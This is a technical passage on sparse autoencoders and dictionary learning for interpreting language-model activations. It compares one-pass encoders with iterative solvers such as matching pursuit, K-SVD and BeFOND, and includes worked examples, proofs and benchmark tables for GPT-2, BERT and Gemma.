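A solver can beat an encoder by choosing better atoms or by giving the same atoms better weights. The three-atom dictionary shows both effects for the activation x = 3d₁ + d₂ = (3, 1, 0). The inner products of x with d₁, d₂ and d₃ are 3, 1 and 2.4, so a TopK encoder with W = Dᵀ and k = 2 picks d₁ and d₃ instead of d₁ and d₂.

| Method | Atoms | Weights | Squared error |
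|---|---|---|---|
| TopK with W = Dᵀ | d₁, d₃ | 3, 2.4 | 3.88 |
| Same atoms, refitted | d₁, d₃ | 2.44, 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Orthogonal matching pursuit | d₁, d₂ | 3, 1 | 0 |

Better weights remove 89 per cent of the error here, and only a different choice of atoms removes the rest.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran two controls to find out which effect mattered on real activations. In one, they froze an L1 autoencoder and learned a new scale and shift for each atom's weight, leaving the atoms and the rule for activating them unchanged. This corrected the shrinkage but improved the reconstructions only a little, and gradient pursuit still did better.

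That result doesn't settle the question, because a fixed scale for each atom cannot do everything a refit can. The right correction depends on which other atoms are active, and it can differ even when the same atoms are active. In the example, the refit multiplies the encoder's weight for d₃ by 0.39, but for the activation (1, 1, 0), where the encoder picks the same two atoms, it multiplies the weight by 0.78. Some of the gap that remains after rescaling could therefore come from poor weights.

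To remove this ambiguity, the team ran another control in which the encoder picked its k largest atoms and their weights were then optimised for each input. Gradient pursuit consistently did better than this too. Since both methods optimise the weights, the remaining difference must come mainly from the choice of atoms. The team gave no figures for this control, so it is unclear how much of the gain that choice explains.

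"Better" here means better at reconstructing the activation and preserving the model's predictions. The atoms that reduce the error most may not be the ones that describe the input best. Google DeepMind compared the two methods' weights for one interpretable atom, using an autoencoder with an L0 of about 40 and a solver set to the same L0. The weights agreed closely when the feature was strongly present but were barely correlated when it was weak. The team did not know whether the weak activations were noise or real features that the two methods detect differently.

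Gradient pursuit also rarely gives an atom a very small weight, because at each step it selects the atom that best matches the part of the activation not yet reconstructed. An encoder, by contrast, can activate many atoms weakly. Part of the encoder's disadvantage at a given L0 therefore comes from atoms that a researcher could drop without making the reconstruction much worse.

The team inspected a few features by hand and found no obvious difference in interpretability. They did not recommend replacing encoders with solvers in general without a more detailed study.

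### Why a one-pass encoder cannot be exact

O'Neill and colleagues prove that an encoder made of one linear map and a simple non-linearity cannot return the right code for every input, so the amortisation gap cannot be zero. They assume that each activation is an exact sum x = Dz of at most k features, where k is at least 2, and that there are more features than dimensions. They also assume the restricted isometry property, so that an ideal solver could recover the codes.

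The proof compares inputs that differ by one feature. The encoder computes ReLU(Wx) = ReLU(Az), where A = WD. A is an N × N matrix, but its rank is at most d because each activation has only d entries.

If feature i is active alone with strength 1, the encoder must return 1 for atom i, so Aᵢᵢ = 1. If feature j then becomes active too, also with strength 1, the weight of atom i must stay the same. This gives

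Aᵢᵢ + Aᵢⱼ = 1, and so Aᵢⱼ = 0.

The same holds for every pair of features, so A must be the identity matrix. The identity has rank N, which is larger than d, so no such encoder exists.

Adding a bias doesn't help, because it cancels when two inputs are compared. Raising the strength of feature i from 1 to 2 must raise the output by exactly 1, so Aᵢᵢ is still 1. The same argument rules out TopK and JumpReLU encoders, since both leave the values of active atoms unchanged.

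For example, this failure occurs with three unit vectors in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, where at most two can be active and weights are non-negative. Every point in the plane then has exactly one code. An encoder with W = Dᵀ returns the correct weight of 1 when d₁ is active alone. For d₁ + d₂, it returns (0.5, 0.5, 0) instead of (1, 1, 0), because the two vectors have an inner product of −0.5. Doubling W would correct the code for d₁ + d₂ but make the code for d₁ wrong.

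In this example the encoder picks the right atoms but gives them the wrong weights, so a refit would recover the true code. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that an encoder must choose the wrong atoms. It also gives no estimate of the gap, which can be small when there are enough dimensions for the accurate linear readouts of Garg and colleagues.

The theorem is also a worst-case result, since a single wrong code is enough to create a gap. Earlier work proved that one-pass encoders that start close to the true dictionary can recover most codes drawn at random from suitable distributions. O'Neill and colleagues explain that this is compatible with the theorem. The theorem doesn't apply to encoders with several layers, including LISTA, because they do more than apply one linear map and a threshold.

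When activations contain noise, even an ideal method can only estimate the probability that a feature is present. In *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) prove that if an atom partly overlaps with another, no single projection of x followed by a fixed function gives the correct probability for every input, even when there are fewer atoms than dimensions. The proof assumes independent on-off features and Gaussian noise. It doesn't cover TopK encoders, because in those, whether one atom is active depends on the values of all the others.

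The obstacle is "explaining away". In their example, a wet lawn could come from rain or a sprinkler, and a wet roof is evidence against the sprinkler, by an amount that depends on how wet the lawn is. A fixed weighted sum of the two observations cannot capture this dependence.

### Better codes need better atoms

O'Neill and colleagues also measured the gap on synthetic activations, most of them with 16 features in 8 dimensions and 3 features active at a time. They compared four methods:

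- an ordinary autoencoder with a one-layer encoder;
- an autoencoder with a multilayer encoder;
- sparse coding, which optimises the codes and its own dictionary by gradient descent;
- the ordinary autoencoder's dictionary with a solver that minimises the L1 objective for each input.

They scored the codes by their mean correlation coefficient (MCC) with the true ones.

When the true dictionary was fixed, the solver started from the ordinary encoder's codes and improved them, reaching the highest MCC, about 0.75. The multilayer encoder scored nearly 10 per cent higher than the one-layer encoder.

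The advantage largely disappeared when the methods had to learn the dictionary. Running the solver on the autoencoder's dictionary gave about the same MCC as using the autoencoder's own encoder, and the multilayer encoder scored only slightly higher. Sparse coding scored over 10 per cent higher than all three. Its atoms were also about 10 per cent closer to the true features than the ordinary autoencoder's.

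So a solver helped when the atoms were correct but did little when an autoencoder had learned them. Barin-Pacela and colleagues later reached a similar conclusion by running FISTA on frozen autoencoder dictionaries. This finding is compatible with Google DeepMind's results, which measured how well the reconstructions preserved the model's predictions. If an atom mixes two features, a solver can lower the error by finding the best weight for the mixture, but that weight won't track either feature on its own.

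The test was limited because O'Neill and colleagues used only 1,024 training activations and a solver that took plain gradient steps. They say a method such as matching pursuit might have done better. When they used least-angle regression to compute the codes while learning a dictionary, it did much better than their own version of sparse coding.

In repeat experiments where some features were much more common and stronger than others, MCC fell from 0.7–0.8 to 0.5–0.6 when the methods had to learn the dictionary. Sparse coding still did best, but by a smaller margin. It also beat the ordinary autoencoder at almost all other numbers of features and dimensions tested, especially where theory predicts that recovery is possible.

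The largest test had 1,000 features in 200 dimensions, with 20 features active. It compared only one-layer and multilayer encoders, both trained directly on the true codes. The multilayer encoders' lead was slightly larger than in the small version of the test, where the best of them scored about 0.1 higher in MCC. This suggests that the limits of a one-layer encoder persist at larger sizes, but it is not evidence about solvers or learned dictionaries.

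#### Compute

O'Neill and colleagues (2024 preprint; ICML 2025) say that better codes need only a minimal increase in compute. The strongest evidence comes from the multilayer encoders, which all overtook the one-layer encoder after about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations in the largest test, regardless of their width.

The claim is weaker for per-input methods. By the paper's formulas, 100 solver steps take about 134 times as many operations as an encoder pass in the 16-feature test, although the solver needs no training when the dictionary is known. The paper reports that sparse coding used about as much compute as a multilayer encoder with 256 hidden units. But its printed formula for sparse coding counts the multiplication by the dictionary once for the whole dataset instead of once per activation. If the plots use this formula, they understate the compute that sparse coding needs.

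#### Interpretability on GPT-2

The paper's test on a real language model used 768-dimensional activations from layer 9 of GPT-2 Small. O'Neill and colleagues trained three dictionaries of 16,896 atoms each on 406 million tokens. The first used a one-layer encoder, the second used a multilayer encoder, and the third used the locally competitive algorithm (LCA) with 100 steps per batch.

To measure interpretability, they used the language model GPT-4o to explain 500 atoms per method, based on the inputs that activated each atom most. A second copy of GPT-4o then used each explanation to predict which new examples would activate the atom, and they scored the predictions by F1.

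| Method | L0 | Normalised error | Dead atoms | Median F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer encoder | 35.7 | 0.061 | 11% | About 0.6 |
| Multilayer encoder | 31.1 | 0.055 | 22% | 0.83 |
| LCA | 18.6 | 0.070 | 0% | About 0.6 |

The L0 for LCA counts only weights above 0.00001, because almost none of its weights were exactly zero.

These scores are evidence against the worry that a more powerful encoder must find less interpretable features. They don't show that the language model uses the features. They are also weak evidence about solvers, because each method learned its own dictionary and O'Neill and colleagues had not tuned LCA for this scale. The researchers could not explain why the multilayer encoder did so well.

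### Per-input inference on language models

Sun, Wang and Hu (2026), in *The Price of Amortized Inference in Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that the shared encoder causes a wider range of faults. They report that higher sparsity usually worsens several of these, including feature absorption, feature splitting, dead atoms and atoms that are active on too many inputs. They say the faults eased significantly when they reduced the encoder's role by making inference partly or fully per-input, and they take this as support for their explanation.

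Vafaii and colleagues describe the same paper's results as mixed. They say extra ISTA steps improved the reconstructions of BatchTopK autoencoders but barely changed their probing scores. Using ISTA without the encoder made splitting worse for a TopK autoencoder on a Gemma model and produced more dead atoms for standard autoencoders on a Pythia model. But on Pythia-160M, partly and fully per-input inference made probes more selective for their target concepts and generally raised scores on tests that intervene in the model.

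Both descriptions can be accurate if most measures improved and some got worse. But if removing the encoder makes some faults worse, amortised inference cannot be the only cause of those faults.

This is to be expected for absorption. In the earlier "short" example, let p be the direction for "begins with S" and q a perpendicular direction for the rest of the word's meaning. If the dictionary contains p and a combined atom, a = (p + q)/√2, then the activation p + q is exactly √2 times a. An exact L1 solver gives p a weight of zero for any positive λ, so the absorption remains even with perfect inference. Removing it would require a different dictionary or objective.

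The number of dead atoms also depends on the solver. An encoder may activate an atom slightly because it overlaps with others. Once a solver accounts for that overlap, the atom may never become active.

Solving for every input separately takes a lot of computation, so Sun and colleagues propose a compromise called LocA-SAE (local amortised SAE). It groups related atoms by the angles between them and uses amortised encoders for the groups instead of refining each code step by step. According to Vafaii and colleagues, LocA-SAE had no dead atoms on Gemma but scored below a standard autoencoder on the same probes, which test how well atoms predict concepts.

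### Decomposing steering vectors

A solver is also useful for vectors that an encoder was never trained to handle, such as steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its output. Researchers can make a steering vector by subtracting the activation for one prompt from the activation for a contrasting prompt. Writing the steering vector as a sum of atoms could show what it changes and help researchers remove the parts they don't want.

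Suppose the two activations are x₁ = Dz₁ + c and x₂ = Dz₂ + c. Their difference is

x₁ − x₂ = D(z₁ − z₂).

Subtracting the two activations cancels the offset c, but the encoder's learned bias still corrects for it. Features that are stronger in the second prompt have negative weights in z₁ − z₂, and a ReLU encoder cannot return negative weights. The difference may also be much shorter than an ordinary activation, and an encoder with fixed thresholds may then miss features that are present.

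A solver can decompose the difference without subtracting c, and can allow weights of either sign. In the three-atom dictionary, the vector d₁ − d₂ = (1, −1, 0) has inner products of 1, −1 and 0 with the atoms. Orthogonal matching pursuit picks d₁ and d₂ and returns the exact code, (1, −1, 0). A solver limited to non-negative weights returns (1, 0, 0), which leaves out the −d₂ term. The version of gradient pursuit that Google DeepMind used would therefore have to allow negative weights.

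Google DeepMind tried decomposing steering vectors for GPT-2 XL with an encoder instead of a solver. One vector was the activation for "Anger" minus the activation for "Calm". The team encoded the "Anger" activation alone, which is an ordinary activation rather than a difference between two. The strongest atom clearly represented anger and carried 16 per cent of the total weight. Adding this atom alone produced more angry text than adding the full steering vector when both did the same damage to the model's predictions.

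The results were less clear for a vector made from "I talk about weddings constantly" and "I do not talk about weddings constantly". The team encoded both activations and subtracted one reconstruction from the other. The resulting vector steered notably worse than the original at medium strengths and slightly better at low and high ones. This approach gives the encoder only ordinary activations, but both reconstructions contain errors. If the prompts share most of their features, those errors can be large compared with the difference between the two activations.

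Negative weights mattered for steering. The vector steered much worse when the team used only interpretable atoms from the prompt about talking constantly. In a separate test, they started with the ten strongest atoms from that prompt. Subtracting the three or five strongest atoms that were active only on the other prompt improved the steering drastically, although the team was not sure why. An encoder that received the difference directly could not have given those atoms negative weights.

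## Learning a dictionary with an iterative solver in the loop

Running a solver on a finished dictionary can improve the codes but not the atoms. To improve the atoms, training has to use the solver's codes, so the solver must run again each time the dictionary changes.

### Alternating minimisation

Alternating minimisation, the classical approach from the first section, starts from a rough dictionary, such as random directions or a sample of activations. It then alternates between finding the codes with a solver such as FISTA and changing D to reduce the squared error. After each change to D, it rescales every atom to length 1.

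Without the rescaling, the atoms would keep growing and the penalty would lose its effect. Suppose every activation is the same feature at strength 1, the only atom points in the right direction, and λ is 0.1. The L1 penalty shrinks the weight to 0.9, so least squares stretches the atom to a length of 1.11 to compensate. The next two rounds stretch it to 1.22 and 1.33.

Rescaling can raise the objective. In this example, the least-squares step lowers it from 0.095 to 0.09. Rescaling the atom while keeping the same reconstruction then raises it to 0.1, and the next coding step brings it back to 0.095. A method can avoid such rises by minimising the error with atom lengths constrained to at most 1.

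Finding the codes and updating the dictionary are each convex problems, but the joint problem is not. Swapping two atoms along with their weights gives an equally good solution. Averaging the two solutions gives both atoms the same direction, and the result is usually worse than either solution, which could not happen if the objective were convex.

Swapped copies are harmless, but other local solutions leave features out. Suppose each activation contains one of two perpendicular features at strength 1, and λ is again 0.1. Suppose also that the first atom matches the first feature, while the second atom has an inner product below 0.1 with both features. The second atom is then never active, so the updates never change it and the second feature is left without an atom. Small changes to either atom do not help. One remedy is to replace an unused atom with an activation that the dictionary reconstructs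 badly.

Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) note in *DB-KSVD* that alternating methods have convergence guarantees only under strong assumptions that typically fail in practice. They also cite a lower bound by Jung and colleagues on the number of activations that any method needs. The bound assumes Gaussian weights and noise and grows with the square of the number of atoms. Going from 16,384 atoms to 524,288 would raise it about a thousandfold.

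### Three ways to update the atoms

The method of optimal directions, which Kjersti Engan and colleagues published in 1999, updates all the atoms together. Let X be the matrix whose columns are the activations and Z the matrix whose columns are their codes. Setting the derivative of ‖X − DZ‖² with respect to D to zero gives (X − DZ)Zᵀ = 0, and so

D = XZᵀ(ZZᵀ)⁻¹.

The matrix ZZᵀ records how strongly each pair of atoms is active together. It has no inverse if some atom is never active, so implementations may add a small constant to its diagonal.

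K-SVD, which Michal Aharon, Michael Elad and Alfred Bruckstein published in 2006, updates one atom at a time and changes that atom's weights as well. For atom j, it takes the activations that use the atom and subtracts every other atom's contribution. What remains forms the columns of an error matrix Eⱼ. K-SVD then finds the direction d and the list of weights w that minimise

‖Eⱼ − dwᵀ‖².

The singular value decomposition of Eⱼ gives the solution. The new atom d is the first left singular vector, which already has length 1, and w is the first right singular vector times the largest singular value. The update never adds atom j to the code of an activation that did not already use it.

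For example, suppose atom j has a weight of 1 on two activations, and the columns of Eⱼ are (2, 0) and (1, 1). Least squares with those weights sets the atom to (1.5, 0.5) and leaves a squared error of 1. K-SVD gives the direction (0.97, 0.23) with weights of 1.95 and 1.20, which leaves an error of 0.76. K-SVD computes these weights without an L1 penalty, so it fits more naturally with a solver that limits the number of atoms.

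Both methods need all the codes before they change the dictionary. Online dictionary learning, which Julien Mairal and colleagues published in 2010, changes it after each activation or small batch. It keeps two running sums,

A = Σ zzᵀ and B = Σ xzᵀ,

which contain everything the least-squares step needs from past activations. For each atom in turn, it computes

uⱼ = dⱼ + (bⱼ − Daⱼ)/Aⱼⱼ, then dⱼ ← uⱼ / max(‖uⱼ‖, 1),

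where aⱼ and bⱼ are the jth columns of A and B. The vector uⱼ is the least-squares value of atom j with the other atoms fixed, and the division shortens it if it is longer than 1. The method can then discard the activations. Since older codes came from a worse dictionary, an implementation can give them less weight in the sums.

The simplest alternative is a gradient step, D ← D + η(x − Dz)zᵀ, followed by rescaling. It needs no table of atom pairs, but it can take many more steps to reach the least-squares answer.

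### Memory and compute at language-model scale

The table gives approximate resource requirements for activations with 2,304 dimensions and 100 active atoms each. The method of optimal directions and K-SVD use a million activations per update, and the other two methods use a batch of 4,096. K-SVD finds each singular vector with ten rounds of power iteration. The memory figures are for 32-bit values and exclude the dictionary.

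| Method | Memory, 16,384 atoms | Memory, 524,288 atoms | Multiplications, 16,384 atoms | Multiplications, 524,288 atoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal directions | 1.2 GB | 1.1 TB | 1.6 × 10¹² | 2.5 × 10¹⁶ |
| K-SVD | 10 GB | 10 GB | 5 × 10¹² | 5 × 10¹² |
| Online, one sweep | 1.2 GB | 1.1 TB | 6 × 10¹¹ | 6 × 10¹⁴ |
| Gradient step | 0.15 GB | 4.8 GB | 1 × 10⁹ | 2 × 10⁹ |

Finding the codes takes more computation than any of these updates. With 16,384 atoms, 100 FISTA iterations take about 8 × 10¹⁵ multiplications for a million activations and 3 × 10¹³ for a batch of 4,096. At large widths, memory limits the methods that store ZZᵀ or A, because these matrices have an entry for every pair of atoms.

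K-SVD avoids that table but has to keep the activations in memory, and each atom's update depends on the ones before it. According to Valentin and colleagues, earlier implementations handled only hundreds of dimensions and tens of thousands of samples. Their version, DB-KSVD, updates a group of atoms in parallel, one per processor thread, using the same dictionary for all of them, and then shares the results before starting the next group. This is not exactly K-SVD, but they found that it did not converge much more slowly. The parallel updates and a faster coding step based on matching pursuit cut the running time from weeks to minutes.

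On activations from Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, DB-KSVD was competitive with autoencoders on six measures from SAEBench, a standard set of tests for dictionaries. K-SVD tended to produce heavily overlapping atoms, so Valentin and colleagues also made a version with Matryoshka training, the nested method that Bussmann and colleagues used to reduce absorption. This version scored better on some of the measures.

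### Sparse coding on BERT

*Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* used alternating minimisation, with FISTA as the solver, to learn transformer factors from the activations of a 12-layer BERT model. Yun and colleagues fitted one dictionary to all layers because each layer adds its output to what it receives, so a feature from an early layer can persist in later ones.

To see where a feature emerged, they averaged an atom's 1,000 largest weights at each layer. Atoms that peaked early usually stood for one meaning of a word. One atom responded to several senses of "left" at the input layer, but by layer 4 its strongest examples all used "left" as a verb meaning to depart. Other atoms developed later. One began to respond to runs of adjectives at layer 4 and became reliable at layer 8. Another began to respond to unit conversions, such as "56 inches (140 cm)", at layer 8.

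They tested the "left" atom on text with human-labelled parts of speech. A logistic regression using only this atom's weight at layer 4 identified uses of "left" as a verb with an F1 of 96.5 per cent, compared with 96.3 for a BERT model fine-tuned to label parts of speech and 94.1 for an older tagger. This shows that a single atom can track a word sense, but the researchers tested only one word and chose the atom themselves, so the result doesn't show how many atoms do this.

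### BeFOND: on/off features and competing explanations

Vafaii and colleagues introduced BeFOND in an October 2026 preprint, so other groups have had little time to test it. It solves for each code iteratively and has no encoder. It models each feature i as on (1) with prior probability πᵢ and off (0) otherwise, independently of the other features. The activation is modeled as the sum of the atoms whose features are on, plus Gaussian noise. An atom's length therefore sets the strength of its feature, so atoms don't need to have length 1, although the researchers still restrict their lengths in practice.

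For each activation, the solver estimates the probability rᵢ that each feature is on. If the noise has variance 1, it minimises

½‖x − Dr‖² + ½Σᵢ ‖dᵢ‖² rᵢ(1 − rᵢ) + β · KL(r, π).

The middle term is a cost for uncertainty, largest when rᵢ is 0.5. The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the estimated probabilities have moved from the prior, and β sets its importance. The solver works with the log-odds uᵢ = log(rᵢ/(1 − rᵢ)), which change according to

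duᵢ/dt = dᵢᵀx − ½‖dᵢ‖² − Σ_{j≠i} (dᵢᵀdⱼ)rⱼ − β(uᵢ − uᵢ⁰),

where uᵢ⁰ is the prior log-odds. The drive dᵢᵀx raises the log-odds of an atom that matches the activation. The sum over j is competition of the kind in LCA, and the final term pulls the estimate back towards the prior. The terms before this pull add up to the amount by which switching feature i on would lower half the expected squared error. With β = 1, the solver therefore comes to rest when each feature's log-odds equal its prior log-odds plus this evidence.

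An ordinary gradient step on uᵢ would multiply all of this by rᵢ(1 − rᵢ), which is about 0.001 for a feature with a probability of 0.001. BeFOND removes this factor by using the natural gradient, which measures a step by how much it changes the probabilities.

In the three-atom example, suppose each feature has a prior probability of 0.1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3. Starting from the prior, the equation settles at 0.97 for each of the two true atoms and below 0.001 for d₃, so it avoids the L1 solver's mistake. But it has another resting point, at 0.04 for each true atom and 0.99 for d₃, where d₃ alone explains the activation. With a fixed dictionary, the L1 objective has no inferior local minima where a solver could get stuck. Vafaii and colleagues acknowledge that strong overlaps can create several local minima, one for each competing explanation.

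In practice, the current estimate replaces the prior after each update. The same activation then counts as evidence again at every step, so the original prior matters less and less. The final values differ from the probabilities Bayes' rule gives for a single observation.

### Why one projection cannot give the right probabilities

The theorem in the previous section says that a fixed function of one projection of x cannot give the exact probability of a feature whose atom partly overlaps with another. The proof is easiest to follow with two atoms. Let w = d₁ᵀd₂, and let a₂ be the log-odds of feature 2 if feature 1 were known to be off. Adding up over both states of feature 2 gives the log-odds of feature 1:

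log(π₁/(1 − π₁)) + d₁ᵀx − ½‖d₁‖² + log[(1 + e^(a₂ − w)) / (1 + e^(a₂))].

The terms before the last logarithm depend on x only through d₁ᵀx, but the last term depends on d₂ᵀx through a₂. When a₂ is very low, feature 2 is almost certainly off and the last term is close to zero. When a₂ is very high, feature 2 is almost certainly on and the last term is close to −w, the correction for overlap. In between, moving x along d₂ changes the log-odds of feature 1. So the direction that matters for feature 1 varies from one input to another, whereas an encoder with a single projection responds to one fixed direction. If the atoms are perpendicular, w is zero, so the last term vanishes and a single projection is enough.

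Vafaii and colleagues measured the difference in their wet-lawn example, where rain and a sprinkler each have a prior probability of 0.1. The lawn is equally wet in two cases, but the roof reading is ambiguous in one and clearly wet in the other.

| Method | Ambiguous roof: rain, sprinkler | Wet roof: rain, sprinkler |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.29, 0.29 | 0.96, 0.03 |
| BeFOND with a fixed prior | 0.23, 0.23 | 0.97, 0.02 |
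| Best single projection | 0.22, 0.14 | 0.96, 0.06 |

BeFOND is also approximate, because it treats the features as independent given the activation. Averaged over inputs, its divergence from the exact probabilities was 0.0085 nats, compared with 0.0216 for the best single-projection encoder. With enough iterations, it provably beats every such encoder on average, provided that the overlaps are weak enough for the objective to have only one minimum. The proof assumes β = 1 and a fixed prior, while the experiments mostly use the changing prior.

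### Keeping rare features from learning slowly

With the probabilities fixed, the dictionary that minimises the expected error on a batch is

D* = ⟨xrᵀ⟩E⁻¹,

where the angle brackets mean an average over the batch and E is the average expected value of zzᵀ. This is the method of optimal directions, with an allowance for uncertainty about each feature. Ordinary gradient descent approaches D* unevenly. For an isolated feature that is on in a share ρ of the inputs, its speed is proportional to ρ, because the other inputs contribute nothing to the atom's gradient.

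BeFOND divides out this dependence on frequency with the update

dD/dt = η(⟨xrᵀ⟩ − DE)Eₚ⁻¹,

where Eₚ is the same matrix as E but computed from the prior probabilities. If the two matrices are equal, the right-hand side becomes −η(D − D*), and every atom approaches its target at the same rate.

Vafaii and colleagues ran their synthetic tests on SynthSAEBench, where feature frequencies range from 0.0005 to 0.4, a ratio of 800. By their analysis, ordinary gradient descent takes at least 800 times as long in its slowest direction as in its fastest. Autoencoders usually train with Adam, an optimiser that scales each step by the recent size of the gradients. The same analysis gives a bound for Adam of the square root of the ratio, about 28, so the possible gain over common practice is smaller than over ordinary gradient descent.

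The equal rates apply within a batch whose codes are already known, but rare features still appear rarely. A feature with a frequency of 0.0005 occurs about once in a batch of 2,048, so its atom is updated from one noisy example at a time. Eₚ also has to match E closely, including in how often pairs of features occur together, which correct average frequencies alone don't ensure.

With 524,288 atoms, storing E would take 1.1 terabytes, the same problem as in online dictionary learning, so BeFOND never builds the matrix. Within a batch, E is a diagonal matrix plus a part made from the batch's probability vectors, so BeFOND can multiply by E and solve equations with it using only those vectors. The learning step does not need to differentiate through the solver's iterations.

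### Recovery of known features

The main synthetic test used one atom for each of the benchmark's 16,384 features. Each method trained on about 200 million activations. The table shows the MCC of the atoms, the F1 for detecting each feature, and the F1 for the rarest quarter of features, each averaged over three runs. The mean-field baseline also runs an iterative solver on each input but learns its dictionary with Adam.

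| Method | MCC | F1, all features | F1, rare features | Dead atoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeFOND | 0.898 | 0.970 | 0.952 | 0.3 |
| Matching pursuit autoencoder | 0.813 | 0.783 | 0.824 | 2 |
| Mean-field with Adam | 0.784 | 0.848 | 0.726 | 570 |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 0.651 | 0.641 | 0.524 | 149 |
| Matryoshka | 0.583 | 0.546 | 0.405 | 5,159 |
| BatchTopK | 0.536 | 0.445 | 0.298 | 1,672 |
| JumpReLU | 0.483 | 0.326 | 0.187 | 8,092 |

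Much of BeFOND's lead over the ordinary autoencoders came from how the baselines were trained. Vafaii and colleagues retrained three of them once each, with measures to keep atoms in use, a falling learning rate and a new target L0. JumpReLU's MCC rose from 0.48 to 0.86, Matryoshka's to 0.84 and BatchTopK's to 0.81. BeFOND remained ahead on all three scores. Its lead remained clearer on rare features, where it scored 0.95 and the best retrained baseline scored 0.85. David Chanin, who co-created the benchmark, also co-wrote the preprint.

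Another test used 4,096 atoms and reduced the number of dimensions, which forces the features to overlap more. From 1,536 down to 384 dimensions, BeFOND's MCC stayed near 0.8. At 384 dimensions, JumpReLU reached 0.71 and BatchTopK 0.62.

Removing the competition between atoms hurt recovery more as the overlaps grew. At 256 dimensions, MCC was 0.69 when atoms could suppress one another and 0.28 without competition. When atoms could only excite one another, almost all 4,096 became active and MCC was again 0.28. These were single runs, but the difference is large enough to support the claim that explaining away matters for learning the atoms as well as for finding the codes.

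The evidence for the learning rule is harder to interpret. With natural gradients for both inference and learning, BeFOND reached an MCC of 0.50 after 1,000 updates. The two variants that used ordinary gradients for learning scored lower even after 100,000. But the mean-field baseline reached 0.78 with Adam, so ordinary gradients are a weak comparison. Each variant also had its own tuned settings.

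### Results on Gemma-2-2B

Vafaii and colleagues then trained dictionaries on 50 million tokens of activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They first whitened the activations, transforming them so that all directions have equal variance and no correlation. They compared the dictionaries with BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders trained on the same data, and with Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of JumpReLU autoencoders. The Gemma Scope autoencoders were trained on 4 billion tokens at the smallest width compared and 8 billion at the others.

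The sparse-probing scores are accuracies for the best single atom, averaged over 113 tasks. RAVEL tests whether changing selected atoms can alter one attribute of an entity, such as a city's country, without altering the others. The table compares BeFOND with the best autoencoder of each kind on each test.

| Atoms | Test | BeFOND | Autoencoder, same data | Gemma Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | Probing | 0.771 | 0.768 | 0.773 |
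| 65,536 | Probing | 0.776 | 0.772 | 0.779 |
| 131,072 | Probing | 0.785 | 0.773 | 0.781 |
| 524,288 | Probing | 0.789 | 0.774 | 0.774 |
| 16,384 | RAVEL | 0.786 | 0.731 | 0.749 |
| 65,536 | RAVEL | 0.814 | 0.745 | 0.749 |
| 131,072 | RAVEL | 0.816 | 0.751 | 0.749 |
| 524,288 | RAVEL | 0.827 | 0.748 | 0.756 |

At the largest width, BeFOND matched Gemma Scope's probing score after about 6 million tokens, while the Gemma Scope autoencoder had trained on 8 billion. This thousandfold difference overstates BeFOND's advantage, because BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders also reached about the same score with only 50 million tokens. Most of Gemma Scope's extra data therefore appears to add little on this test. Gemma Scope also scored higher at 131,072 atoms than at 524,288. Its best autoencoder at the largest width had an L0 of only 227, and probing scores at that width rose with L0.

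BeFOND's steady gains with width are better evidence in its favor, since autoencoders trained on the same data improved by only about 0.006 on probing between the smallest and largest widths. Even so, BeFOND's probing lead at the largest width is only 1.5 percentage points with single-atom probes and 0.3 points when the probe can use five atoms. When the single-atom probes were scored on how well they rank positive examples above negative ones, BeFOND led the same-data autoencoders only at the largest width.

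BeFOND's advantage on RAVEL is much larger and holds at every width. At 524,288 atoms, BeFOND did better than BatchTopK at both changing the intended attribute and preserving the others.

### What BeFOND costs

Like ISTA, BeFOND needs two products with the dictionary per inference step. With one more product for Dᵀx, the ten steps in the Gemma tests take about as much computation as 21 encoder passes. That is 0.8 billion multiplications per token with 16,384 atoms and 25 billion with 524,288. On the hardware assumed earlier, encoding a million tokens at the larger width would take about four minutes, compared with 12 seconds for an encoder. The solver cannot skip inactive atoms without approximation, because every atom has a probability above zero.

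Probing scores peaked within the first few steps, so a researcher who only needs to detect concepts could stop early. RAVEL scores generally kept improving with more steps. In the main synthetic test, BeFOND used 200 steps per activation.

BeFOND took 12 to 14 times as long to train as BatchTopK. With 524,288 atoms, the first million tokens took 989 seconds on eight H200 GPUs, compared with 70 seconds for BatchTopK. At those rates, BatchTopK could process about 700 million tokens in the time BeFOND takes for 50 million. Vafaii and colleagues did not compare the two at equal training time, although Gemma Scope's RAVEL scores suggest that more data alone would not close the gap between the two methods.

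They list the amount of computation required as a limitation and suggest adding momentum so that inference needs fewer steps. They also want to represent dependencies between pairs of features, which the current solver does not model because it assigns each feature its own probability. The on/off model also has no separate weight for how strongly a feature is present. A mildly angry sentence and a furious one would need different atoms, or different probabilities that the anger feature is on.

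## Learning a dictionary with a greedy solver in the loop

A greedy solver can also supply the codes during dictionary learning. DB-KSVD, from the previous section, codes the activations with a version of matching pursuit and then fits the atoms to those codes. Two other methods from 2025 build the dictionary differently. MP-SAE trains its atoms by gradient descent through the solver's steps. ITDA stores activations that the solver reconstructs badly as new atoms and never adjusts them.

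### Matching pursuit as an encoder

Costa and colleagues designed the matching pursuit sparse autoencoder (MP-SAE), which uses matching pursuit in place of an encoder. It starts from the residual x − c and takes a fixed number of steps, T, each time picking one atom and subtracting its contribution. Each step becomes one layer of a network, which is called unrolling; LISTA unrolls ISTA in the same way. All the layers share the matrix D, so an MP-SAE has no encoder weights and about half the parameters of an ordinary autoencoder with the same number of atoms.

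Training minimises the squared length of the final residual. If step t picks atom d, the residual changes from rₜ₋₁ to

rₜ = rₜ₋₁ − (dᵀrₜ₋₁)d.

The choice of atom changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. Backpropagation treats the choice as fixed and differentiates the rest. Let w = dᵀrₜ₋₁ be the weight from this step, and let g be the gradient of half the squared error with respect to rₜ. The chain rule then gives the gradient for the atom:

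−wg − (dᵀg)rₜ₋₁.

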